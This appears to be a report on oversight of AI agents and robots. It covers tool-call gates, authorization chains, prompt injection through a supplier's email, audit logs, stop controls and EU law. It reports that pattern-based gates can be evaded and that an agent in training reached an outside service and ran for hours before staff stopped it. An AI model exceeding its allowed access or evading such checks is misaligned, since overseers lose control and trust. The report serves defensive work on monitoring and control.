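*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate, Aegis, that checks tool calls in three stages. It first extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text that an attacker has buried in nested fields. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as a database query with a hidden command to delete a table. Finally, it applies the operator's own rules. Aegis allows calls with low or medium risk, blocks those that break a rule and holds high-risk ones for a person to review. The agent pauses for up to five minutes while a call is on hold.

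Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

The delay is the most convincing of these results. A test with 48 attacks is too small to show that a gate is secure. Even if the attacks were a random sample of what attackers try, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 48. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers derived the attacks from published techniques of the same kinds that Aegis's patterns look for. The code is public, so an attacker can read the patterns and write attacks that avoid them. Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis may miss new variants, and they exclude calls that bypass the software Aegis uses to intercept requests.

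None of the seven attack categories covers an honest mistake. A mistaken order for 4,000 cartons of tape contains no suspicious text, so Aegis would hold it only if the operator had written a rule like the one above.

All the false alarms came from legitimate database queries that contained the word OR, which attackers also use. An operator can make an exception for a particular tool. Without an exception, an agent that made 2,000 calls a day would cause about 24 false alarms a day if its calls resembled those in the test.

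#### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, an agent about to transfer money has to ask the user first unless the recipient is a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

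In simulated household tasks, AgentSpec stopped an agent from completing any of the dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the agent had completed as many as 79% of the tasks in one hazard category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that their language can express such rules, but they didn't test whether a rule writer would think of them before an accident.

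The tests on agents that write code give a better idea of the work these checks create. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers inspected them and judged 58 of them harmless enough to run. A company would have to pay someone to inspect flagged programs in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, to write the rules. On the household tasks, about 96% of the alarms from its rules were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models may do better. Anyone reviewing a model's rules should still look for missing ones, which are much harder to spot than mistakes in the rules it wrote.

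### Checking a robot while it moves

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) combines a check before each action with monitoring during it, because a robot's movement takes time and one that was acceptable at the start may become dangerous when someone walks in. A single check beforehand may be enough for a purchase, which is a single event.

In this design, the agent can't command the robot directly. It requests a packaged skill, such as grasping an object. Each package lists the skill's preconditions, required permissions and risk level, and whether the robot can reverse the action. The system checks whether the agent may use the skill at all, then whether it may use it with these settings in this place. The system can allow the request, deny it, escalate it to a person or modify it. For example, it might let the robot grasp an object in a shared workspace, but with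 less force and at a lower speed. The agent then doesn't have to make a new plan, and an auditor can compare what the agent requested with what the robot received.

Once the robot moves, a monitor checks for excessive force or speed, entry into forbidden zones, people nearby and other problems. If it detects a problem, the system can pause or stop the robot, try to return it to an earlier safe position or call a person.

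The researchers simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and ran 1,000 trials with each of six methods. Two of the methods imitated earlier systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a plan only before the robot starts it.

| Method | Unauthorised requests stopped | Violations detected during movement | Successful recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Simple fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
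| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style check beforehand | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style check beforehand | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full system | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The table supports the general argument that a check before an action can't detect what goes wrong later, but the exact figures mean much less. The researchers set the monitor's chance of detecting each violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the environment. Those settings average 60%, so the result of 61.3% mostly reproduces them. When the researchers raised the setting to 100%, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations. They warn that a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but their comparison of settings doesn't measure how many.

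The monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came close. It checks for people only when set to the shared-workspace profile, so an operator who chose the wrong profile would turn this protection off. The warehouse would still need its safety-rated scanner, which doesn't depend on such a profile.

Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the checks. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands from nowhere else, which an engineer would have to establish on a real machine. The checks can also pass a request they should reject, and in the simulation the system let through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests. It rejected none of the 493 legitimate ones, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden actions and expect false rejections in practice.

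Their system has not yet controlled a physical robot, and it suits only agents that call separate skills. When a single model turns camera images directly into continuous movement, there are no skill requests to intercept, so the checks would have to limit speed or position instead. For reactions that must take less than a millisecond, the researchers recommend leaving safety to the robot's controller.

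### Whose authority does an agent carry?

The purchasing rule checks what the agent is buying, but not who asked for it. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to buy anything asks the agent to order a €4,000 coffee machine from an approved supplier. The agent has permission to buy, so the rule allows the order. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad authority on behalf of someone who has none.

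Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace authority from the user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. They recommend deciding whether to authorize each tool call when it is made, because a log-in at the start of the day proves which agent is calling but not that someone with the right to request a particular purchase did so.

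Authority should narrow as it passes down the delegation chain. The supervisor might be allowed to spend €20,000 on an order. She lets the order agent spend €5,000 without asking her, and the order agent lets a sub-agent spend €1,000 today on packaging. If the sub-agent requests 400 cartons of tape for €3,600, version 7 of the rule would allow the purchase, but the sub-agent's limit should block it. The enforcement point can apply that limit only if it has access to the whole chain.

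Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy problem. If a supplier's email tells the agent to reorder tape, the agent has the authority to buy it, but the supplier has no authority to direct the purchase. A check would therefore need to know what prompted a purchase as well as who is making it. That is difficult because a model combines everything it has read and may not be able to reliably identify which text led to the order. A cautious operator could hold for approval any purchase the agent proposes after reading outside mail, but this would require many more approvals.

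#### The AIMS draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on guidance in this area. The starting point is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) that relies on existing protocols rather than new ones.

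In an IETF draft, a capitalised MUST marks a requirement, as "shall" does in an ISO standard. The draft requires every agent to have a unique identifier and credentials with an expiry date. The language model must not have access to those credentials, so that an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. Where an agent acts for a user, the system keeps the user's details, uses them in each decision and records them in the audit trail. In the warehouse, this would let the rule block the trainee's coffee machine.

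The draft doesn't explain how to turn a task into permissions. A supervisor might tell the agent to keep the warehouse stocked for Christmas, and someone has to decide which suppliers, goods and amounts that covers. If the permissions are too broad, every later check will enforce those same broad limits.

The draft treats policy and compliance as separate components of the system, with compliance measuring how the system is working against its stated policies. An operator can make that comparison for a past decision only if it knows which rules applied at the time, so it makes sense to keep every version of a rule, with its author, reviewer and effective date. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the document and replaced it with its own version, as the IETF's page for Kasselman and colleagues shows. It is still a draft, so an operator can borrow from it but can't yet claim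 to follow a finished standard.

### Auditing the check

An auditor who doubts a decision can rerun the check if the log records the request as the engine received it, the version of the rule, any information the engine looked up, the decision and any approval. The auditor feeds the same information into the same version of the rule and compares the result with the logged decision. If the log shows that the engine allowed an order for €36,000 without approval under version 7, but version 7 holds the order in the auditor's rerun, the engine was faulty or someone changed the rule or the record.

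It is easy to forget to log the information that the engine looked up. If the log names the supplier but doesn't include the approved list as it stood that day, the auditor can't tell whether the supplier was on it. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control system that gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover. If a rule depended on this score, an auditor couldn't repeat the check unless the log included the score at the moment of the decision.

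A decision can be audited by repeating it, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input. The Open Agent Passport, a specification presented in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), relies on this property. Its checks use fixed rules and produce a signed record of each decision. In a test of 1,000 decisions, the median delay was 53 milliseconds, about six times the figure for Aegis, though the two tests used different set-ups.

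Repeating the logged decisions can't reveal a purchase that never went through the check. To find one, the auditor needs a source outside the system, such as the suppliers' invoices. An invoice without a matching "allow" decision means an order bypassed the enforcement point or the log is incomplete.

Operators that check the same rule in several places can also compare the checks. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* applies differential testing, in which testers give the same input to several programs that should agree and investigate any differences. If the warehouse enforced its spending limit both in the agent's software and at a gateway, a test order of exactly €5,000 might show that one check allows only orders below the limit, while the other also allows orders equal to it.

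Many agent projects couldn't support such an audit today. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined the software that surrounds models and runs their tool calls, and found no record of security events in 40% of the projects. Another 20% kept structured records with details such as times and users, and only 5% had tamper-evident ones.

### Rules that are hard to write, or wrong

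The rule "buy only what the warehouse needs" would prevent most bad purchases, but an engine can't apply it, because someone has to judge what the warehouse needs. The operator can use a measurable substitute, such as holding any order for more than three months' normal use. If the warehouse uses 400 cartons a month, this would catch the order for 4,000. It would also hold a sensible order before Christmas, which would take the supervisor a minute to deal with. Substitutes work well where a false alarm does little harm and someone is available to handle it.

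Harmless steps can also add up to harm. The agent could place ten orders of 400 cartons, and version 7 would allow each one. A rule on total daily spending would catch this, because the second order would bring the total to €7,200 and the engine would hold it. But the agent could spread the orders over ten days, or ten agents could each place one. Fixed rules can cover some predictable harmful sequences. Nian and colleagues give the example of forbidding an agent to contact an outside network after reading a certain class of data, unless the sensitive parts have been removed first. But nobody can list every harmful combination in advance, and Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

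Some designers add a second language model to judge what fixed rules can't. In the six-layer check in *Governed MCP* (2026), a filter for suspicious patterns caught only about 13 of 50 hostile prompts by itself, so a later layer uses a model to classify each request. But the second model can also be wrong, as the one in the HazardArena tests was, and it may fall for the same trick as the first.

Operators can limit the damage from the second model's mistakes by letting it block or hold an action but never allow one that a fixed rule has stopped. A mistake then causes a delay or leaves the warehouse protected only by the fixed rules. The log should include the model's version, the text it received and its answer, because an auditor who runs the same model again may get a different answer.

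A rule can also cover every case and still be wrong. Suppose the supplier starts selling tape in boxes of ten cartons at €90 a box, but the warehouse's software still reads the quantity as cartons and someone enters the new price as €9 a carton. An order for 400 will then bring 400 boxes and a bill for €36,000. The engine will calculate €3,600 and allow it. An auditor who repeats the decision will get the same answer, and the log will show full compliance with version 7.

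To find such errors, someone has to compare the rule's results with what the warehouse intended. Before a new version takes effect, the operator can run it on last year's orders and ask a buyer to review every decision that changes. Afterwards, the operator can compare the engine's totals with the suppliers' bills. In this example, the first invoice would reveal the mistake if the person paying it also saw the engine's figure.

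## What must an override do in software and in a moving machine?

A policy check can stop only the actions that its rules cover, and the rules may be wrong, as with the tape that the supplier started selling in boxes of ten. The warehouse also needs an override for problems that nobody wrote a rule about. A person can step in before, during or after an action, and needs different information in each case.

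### Five kinds of human authority

| Kind | Example | What the person must see | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval beforehand | The supervisor approves each purchase above €5,000 | The exact request, its cost and what prompted it | Until the request expires |
| Escalation | Software refers an unusual order to her | The request and the reason for referring it | Until the request expires |
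| Interruption | She stops the robot | What the robot is doing, and a control that works | Seconds or less |
| Takeover | She moves the arm with a hand-held control | The load, the arm's position and any unfinished jobs | As long as the robot can safely wait |
| Review afterwards | A buyer checks last week's purchases | The log and the suppliers' invoices | Until the supplier ships or the right to return goods ends |

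Approval gives a person the most time to decide, because nothing happens until they answer. But the system has to ask early enough. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment records consent too late.

Escalating only risky actions reduces the number of approval requests, but something has to identify which actions are risky. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky operations and sends them back to the user. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the feature differently, with a separate reviewer agent giving final approval in borderline cases. If the reviewer agent decides, no person has approved the action, and the reviewer may miss the same risks as the first agent.

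A person doesn't need to know what went wrong to interrupt a system, so a stop control that asks for a reason first wastes time. Taking over requires much more information, since someone who doesn't know that the gripper is holding a carton might open the gripper and drop the carton.

Reviewing actions afterward can reveal patterns that no single action shows, though it can't prevent the first mistake. After OpenAI releases a model, its agents and human reviewers look for misuse and can combine evidence from several accounts. In the warehouse, a weekly review could find ten orders of 400 cartons, each small enough to pass the purchasing rule.

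### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 adds

ISO and IEC's technical specification on override, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, April 2024), defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, and acts through control points such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver.

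A system is controllable if it shows the controller enough of its state to be controlled, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. To control the arm in the warehouse, the supervisor therefore needs both a working stop button and a camera picture clear enough to show whether the arm is carrying anything.

The specification treats takeover as a transfer of control, in which one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. Mistakes are likely during the transfer. If the agent releases control before the supervisor has taken over, nobody is directing the arm. If both have control at once, the arm may receive conflicting commands.

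TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. So if the supervisor's screen loses contact with the robot, she should treat the robot as unsafe even if it is probably standing still. The definition is too strict if read literally, because an arm that stops harmlessly above a shelf still delays an order, which is an unwanted consequence. An operator would have to decide which consequences make a state unsafe.

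The advice on choosing states is more practical. Each state should be meaningful, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. "Lifting" is a poor choice for the warehouse arm because it doesn't distinguish a full gripper from an empty one. "At rest, holding a load" would give the supervisor the information she needs.

TS 8200 describes a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI's work and another that controls the first. There must be a way to stop the AI that does not depend on the model obeying an instruction to stop.

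The specification contains some requirements but is mainly guidance, according to its introduction. It also doesn't require the controller to be human, so a maker could meet both conditions with a program in charge. ISO and IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Human oversight also depends on someone pressing the stop button in time.

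### Stopping a software agent

To stop the warehouse agent, the operator has to halt the model's output, revoke the agent's credentials, cancel queued work and undo whatever actions it can.

#### Halting output

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the company's safeguards from training to public release. For research, OpenAI built a central stop system called Control Room, which 凤凰网 describes in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To end a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

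The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly caches permissions instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that the stop works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

The 35 seconds cover only the time after the decision to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September. An alert went off about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached an outside service, and an employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Even if the employee had decided to stop the run immediately on acknowledging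 the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have had about 15 minutes online.

To shorten the decision, an operator could set the system to stop a job unless someone confirms within a few minutes that the alert is false. This deadline would help only if the automatic stop worked, and the September run continued because an automatic stop didn't work.

Halting output also does not affect earlier tool calls. If the warehouse agent made a call every three seconds, it could make 11 more in 35 seconds, and the robot would continue any jobs it had already received. The operator should also block calls at the policy enforcement point, where a stop can take effect on the next call.

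#### Revoking credentials and cancelling jobs

If only the enforcement point has the supplier's log-in details, blocking the agent there ends its access. If the agent has its own credentials, the operator has to cancel them with each service that accepts them. Some services check only a credential's signature and expiry time, so a cancelled credential issued for an hour may keep working until the hour is up. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but require more frequent renewals.

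An override must also stop sub-agents. If the packaging sub-agent has its own credentials, it can still spend its €1,000 after the supervisor revokes the order agent's authority. The operator therefore needs a record of which agent delegated authority to which, so that one override can stop them all.

Jobs already in a robot's queue can still run after the agent stops, because the queue doesn't need a model. It's usually better to cancel these jobs than to pause them. If they are only paused, a restart an hour later could send the robot into an aisle where someone is now working. ISO 13850 similarly requires that resetting an emergency stop button not restart the machine.

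#### Undoing what can be undone

Some actions are easy to reverse, such as a change to a stock record that has a backup. Others can be corrected only at a cost, such as an order that the supplier will cancel for a fee, and some are permanent. In an example from Shi and DiFranzo, someone can roll back a software agent's code changes, but a message the agent sent remains public. The operator should sort the agent's tools into these groups before the agent uses them, and require approval for permanent actions with serious consequences.

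Undoing a purchase also requires access to the purchasing system. If the stop revokes everyone's credentials, nobody can cancel the tape order, so a supervisor needs separate access for recovery.

Public documents on agents contain little about recovery. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources. The way agents use tools was clear in 40 of the 63, but the placement of checkpoints was clear in only six and recovery in two. They chose sources for their technical detail, so they would probably have found even less in a random sample. But they looked only at public sources, and companies may have controls that they don't describe publicly.

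### Stopping a robot

When the enforcement point blocks a software message, nothing physical happens, but a robot that stops halfway through a job may be holding something heavy. Qin and colleagues note that many physical tasks can't pause safely unless the system preserves its state, such as the grip on an object.

#### Robots that balance

Cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall because it stays upright only through constant small corrections. Take a humanoid whose centre of mass is at a height h of 0.9 metres. If its joints stay stiff but it stops correcting its balance, an initial lean θ₀ grows approximately as

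θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A lean of 5 degrees becomes 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds, which gives a person beside the robot little time to move.

The designer can instead keep the power on while the robot stands still, or have it crouch before the power goes off. But both methods need the balance controller to work during the stop, so that controller becomes part of the safety function and has to be reliable enough for that role. An arm on a wide, stable base doesn't have this problem, since its brakes can hold it without the motion controller. If a humanoid's balance controller fails, the robot will probably fall whatever anyone does, and people are safe only if they are beyond its reach as it falls.

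#### Grippers and loads

A gripper holding a load must not open when someone stops the robot. A spring can keep a mechanical gripper closed without power. A suction gripper needs a pump or a reserve of vacuum, so it can hold a carton only for a limited time after the power fails.

A gripper that stays closed is dangerous if it has trapped someone's hand. The robot therefore needs a manual release that works without power, placed where nobody would use it by accident under a raised load.

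#### Planned exits

An operator may withdraw permission for a job even when the robot is working properly and nobody is in danger. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Stopping midway can create a new risk, so Gill-Lakhowal recommends approved exit states, the conditions a machine should end up in when it loses permission.

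Some machines already have suitable exits. PackML, a common set of operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, may define them. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether these exits cover every case. For the warehouse arm, the right exit depends on when permission ends:

| Stage of the job | Planned exit |
| --- | --- |
| The gripper is empty | Move the arm clear and park it |
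| The gripper has closed on a carton that is still on the rack | Open the gripper and park the arm |
| The carton is in the air | Stop and hold it, then lower it onto an approved shelf |
| The carton is on the belt | Stop the belt and have a person remove the carton |

These exits should run as conventional programs on the robot, so that they work without the agent and without a network connection.

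### A stop in mid-lift

Suppose the mobile base is parked and the arm is lifting a 7.2 kg carton of children's medicine, 1.5 metres above the floor. The supervisor reads a notice recalling that batch while the agent is using its purchasing tool to buy more of the medicine.

She needs a single control that stops both the robot and the agent. If she stops only the robot, the arm will hold the carton safely, but the purchasing tool will stay active and the agent may buy extra stock to make up for the delayed order. If she stops only the agent, it will buy nothing more, but the arm will finish its current command and put the recalled medicine on the belt.

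The times below are invented, except that the model takes as long to halt as OpenAI's can.

| Time after the stop | Purchasing | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | The enforcement point refuses new calls | The arm starts to brake |
| 0.4 seconds | No new orders can leave | The arm is at rest with its gripper closed and power on |
| 2 seconds | Software cancels queued orders and revokes credentials | Software cancels the robot's remaining jobs |
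| 35 seconds | The model has stopped producing output | The arm is still holding the carton |
| 3 minutes | The supervisor asks the supplier to cancel an order that left just before the stop | She checks the area and starts the planned exit |

The robot stays powered on because nobody is in immediate danger and the arm will need to move again. Its safety controller checks that the arm remains still, and its brakes should hold the arm if the power fails. If the gripper uses suction, the supervisor also needs to know how long the gripper can hold the carton without power.

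She then lets the arm lower the carton onto a shelf for recalled goods. This is a new movement, and the log should record that she authorised it, since the agent no longer has any authority. The scanner must stay active because someone could walk up to the arm while it's moving. She must first get anyone standing below the carton out of the way.

If the arm had been about to hit someone, she should have used the emergency stop. Recovery might take longer, but preventing the injury matters more.

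Before restarting the agent, someone has to take the batch off the list of approved goods. Otherwise, the agent may send the robot back for the next carton.

### How well do people oversee agents?

Both the stop and the planned exit depend on the supervisor reading the recall notice and acting on it. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which people sometimes accepted an AI's recommendation because checking took more effort than relying on it. They also warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent.

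Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. A careful reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge that, one would need to know how many of the bad requests they rejected.

The data on automatic approval are clearer, because nobody reviews those actions beforehand. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Anthropic explains, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default settings require approval of every action, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to their taste.

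Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. They seem to approve fewer individual actions and intervene when something looks wrong, which works only while they are watching. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, so someone who looked away for a minute would often find the work finished. A programmer can usually restore the old code afterwards, but if a robot has injured someone, its supervisor can't undo the harm.

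#### Independent devices and fewer approvals

Some of these problems go away if independent devices handle the urgent dangers and people approve only the most important actions. The case for using a device to prevent collisions is very strong. If a person takes a second to notice a danger and press a button, the warehouse arm needs 2.6 metres more separation than it would with an instant response. A scanner reacts in about a tenth of a second and isn't slowed by fatigue.

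But a scanner can't read a recall notice, and automatic stops also fail. In September, people had to end OpenAI's run because the automatic stop didn't work. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, the robot carried on unsafely after 100% of violations without monitoring and 22.2% with it, though this result depends heavily on the detection rates they chose. So devices should handle the fast, measurable dangers, but someone must still be able to step in when a device fails.

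The argument for fewer approvals depends on where the operator places them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful. If the supervisor spends five seconds on each, she needs 83 minutes and might catch two of the ten. If the system shows her only 20 requests, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. Even if she then catches 80% of the harmful requests she sees, she will catch more than before only if the 20 include more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

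These catch rates are invented, and Anthropic's data can't supply real ones. Users also chose their own settings, so the data don't show whether fewer approvals made anyone more careful. Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting a checkpoint before an action when it is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when it could affect other people. Fewer approvals may be worthwhile if the 20 requests include the most damaging mistakes, even if more small mistakes get through.

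The form of the request matters too. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which interruptions helped only when they made people think rather than click out of habit. The warehouse could ask the supervisor to enter the quantity she expects before it shows her the agent's order. If she types 400 and the agent has asked for 4,000, she will probably notice the difference.

### What a tester can measure

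A standard could require an operator to prove that its override works. Testers should measure stopping time until the effect ends, for instance until a robot arm is at rest or a supplier's system refuses an order. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the actuator, the part that moves the machine. Testers should measure detection and decision separately, because a fast halt can hide a slow response to the alert. They should also report the slowest result, since an average can hide a dangerous delay.

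To test coverage, someone can trigger the stop, try a harmless call from every agent and sub-agent, and check that every queue is empty. Any call that gets through reveals a gap. By November 2026, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI's services for customers have separate arrangements, so a warehouse that rents a model can't assume the 35-second figure applies to its agent.

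The stop should also work independently of the model. Testers can check this by repeating the stop with the model switched off, then with the agent's software frozen, then with the network disconnected. When the control system fails, it makes sense to block all output from a model that produces text, but a robot that loses contact needs to carry out its planned exit.

Drills should happen regularly and at unpredictable moments. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authorisation at random points in a job and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved exit. A stop that fails one time in 20 has just under a 5% chance of passing 60 drills in a row, so a few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. Drills should also test people. The operator could disable the supplier connection, mix some obviously wrong purchases in with the real requests, and count how many the supervisor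 catches.

The log should record every use of the override, including who triggered it, what the screen showed, when each part stopped, which exit the robot took and who authorised the restart. Approval times are also useful, because a supervisor who regularly approves five-field orders in under a second probably isn't reading them. The operator should reduce the number of requests before blaming her.

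## What does European law require, and which standards will fill in the detail?

The warehouse operator has good reasons to log approvals and test its stop button, but European law requires such measures only for some uses. The strictest product requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on whether it is an agent. Robots also come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Some copies still show 14 January, a date the EU has corrected.

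### Which uses are high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants and managing workers. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and machines. This second route applies only if the AI is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

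| What the AI does in the warehouse | High-risk? | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys tape | No | No high-risk duties |
| Gives picking jobs to workers according to their past speed | Yes, under Annex III | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
| Sends jobs to a robot with a separate, conventional scanner | Probably not | Machinery Regulation |
| Decides when the robot must stop for a person | Yes, if the model's safety function needs outside assessment | Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

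The purchasing agent could waste €36,000 without being high-risk, because Annex III doesn't include buying supplies. It could become high-risk if the operator also used it to assign work to staff, because Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. The Act exempts some systems in these areas if they pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, such as a system that ranks workers by speed.

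The robot is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

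The order agent might meet this definition, because its failure could put a recalled medicine on the outgoing belt. It still wouldn't be high-risk, because a robot with a conventional scanner doesn't normally need outside assessment. The high-risk duties therefore don't cover this error, even though it could make a customer's child sick.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. A warehouse that buys an agent to assign picking jobs is a deployer.

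#### Logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use starts and ends, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require any specific fields, such as the time, in the picking agent's logs.

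Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a worker who is denied a promotion in December and wants to know which tasks the agent gave her in January of that year.

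#### Oversight and incidents

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a maximum stopping time or requires a test of how many bad decisions supervisors catch.

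Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The provider needs a written plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a picking agent that discriminated against older workers could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the provider may not know what happens in someone else's warehouse, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to tell it about a serious incident immediately.

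### New dates and a separate route for machinery

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The delay is 16 months for uses listed in Annex III and a year for AI in products.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 comes into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
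| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses in the AI Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in products; deadline for the new machinery requirements |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates.

The duties do not apply to systems already on the market at the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. One unit is enough to qualify, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its picking agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, provided it leaves the design unchanged. Developers often replace the AI model inside an agent, and the exemption then depends on whether the new AI model counts as a significant change.

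Regulation 2026/1744 also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, which already included cars and aircraft, EU lawmakers instead write matching requirements into the product laws.

For high-risk AI in machinery, the only provisions that now apply directly are Article 6(1), Article 60a on tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, will apply once the Machinery Regulation contains the matching requirements.

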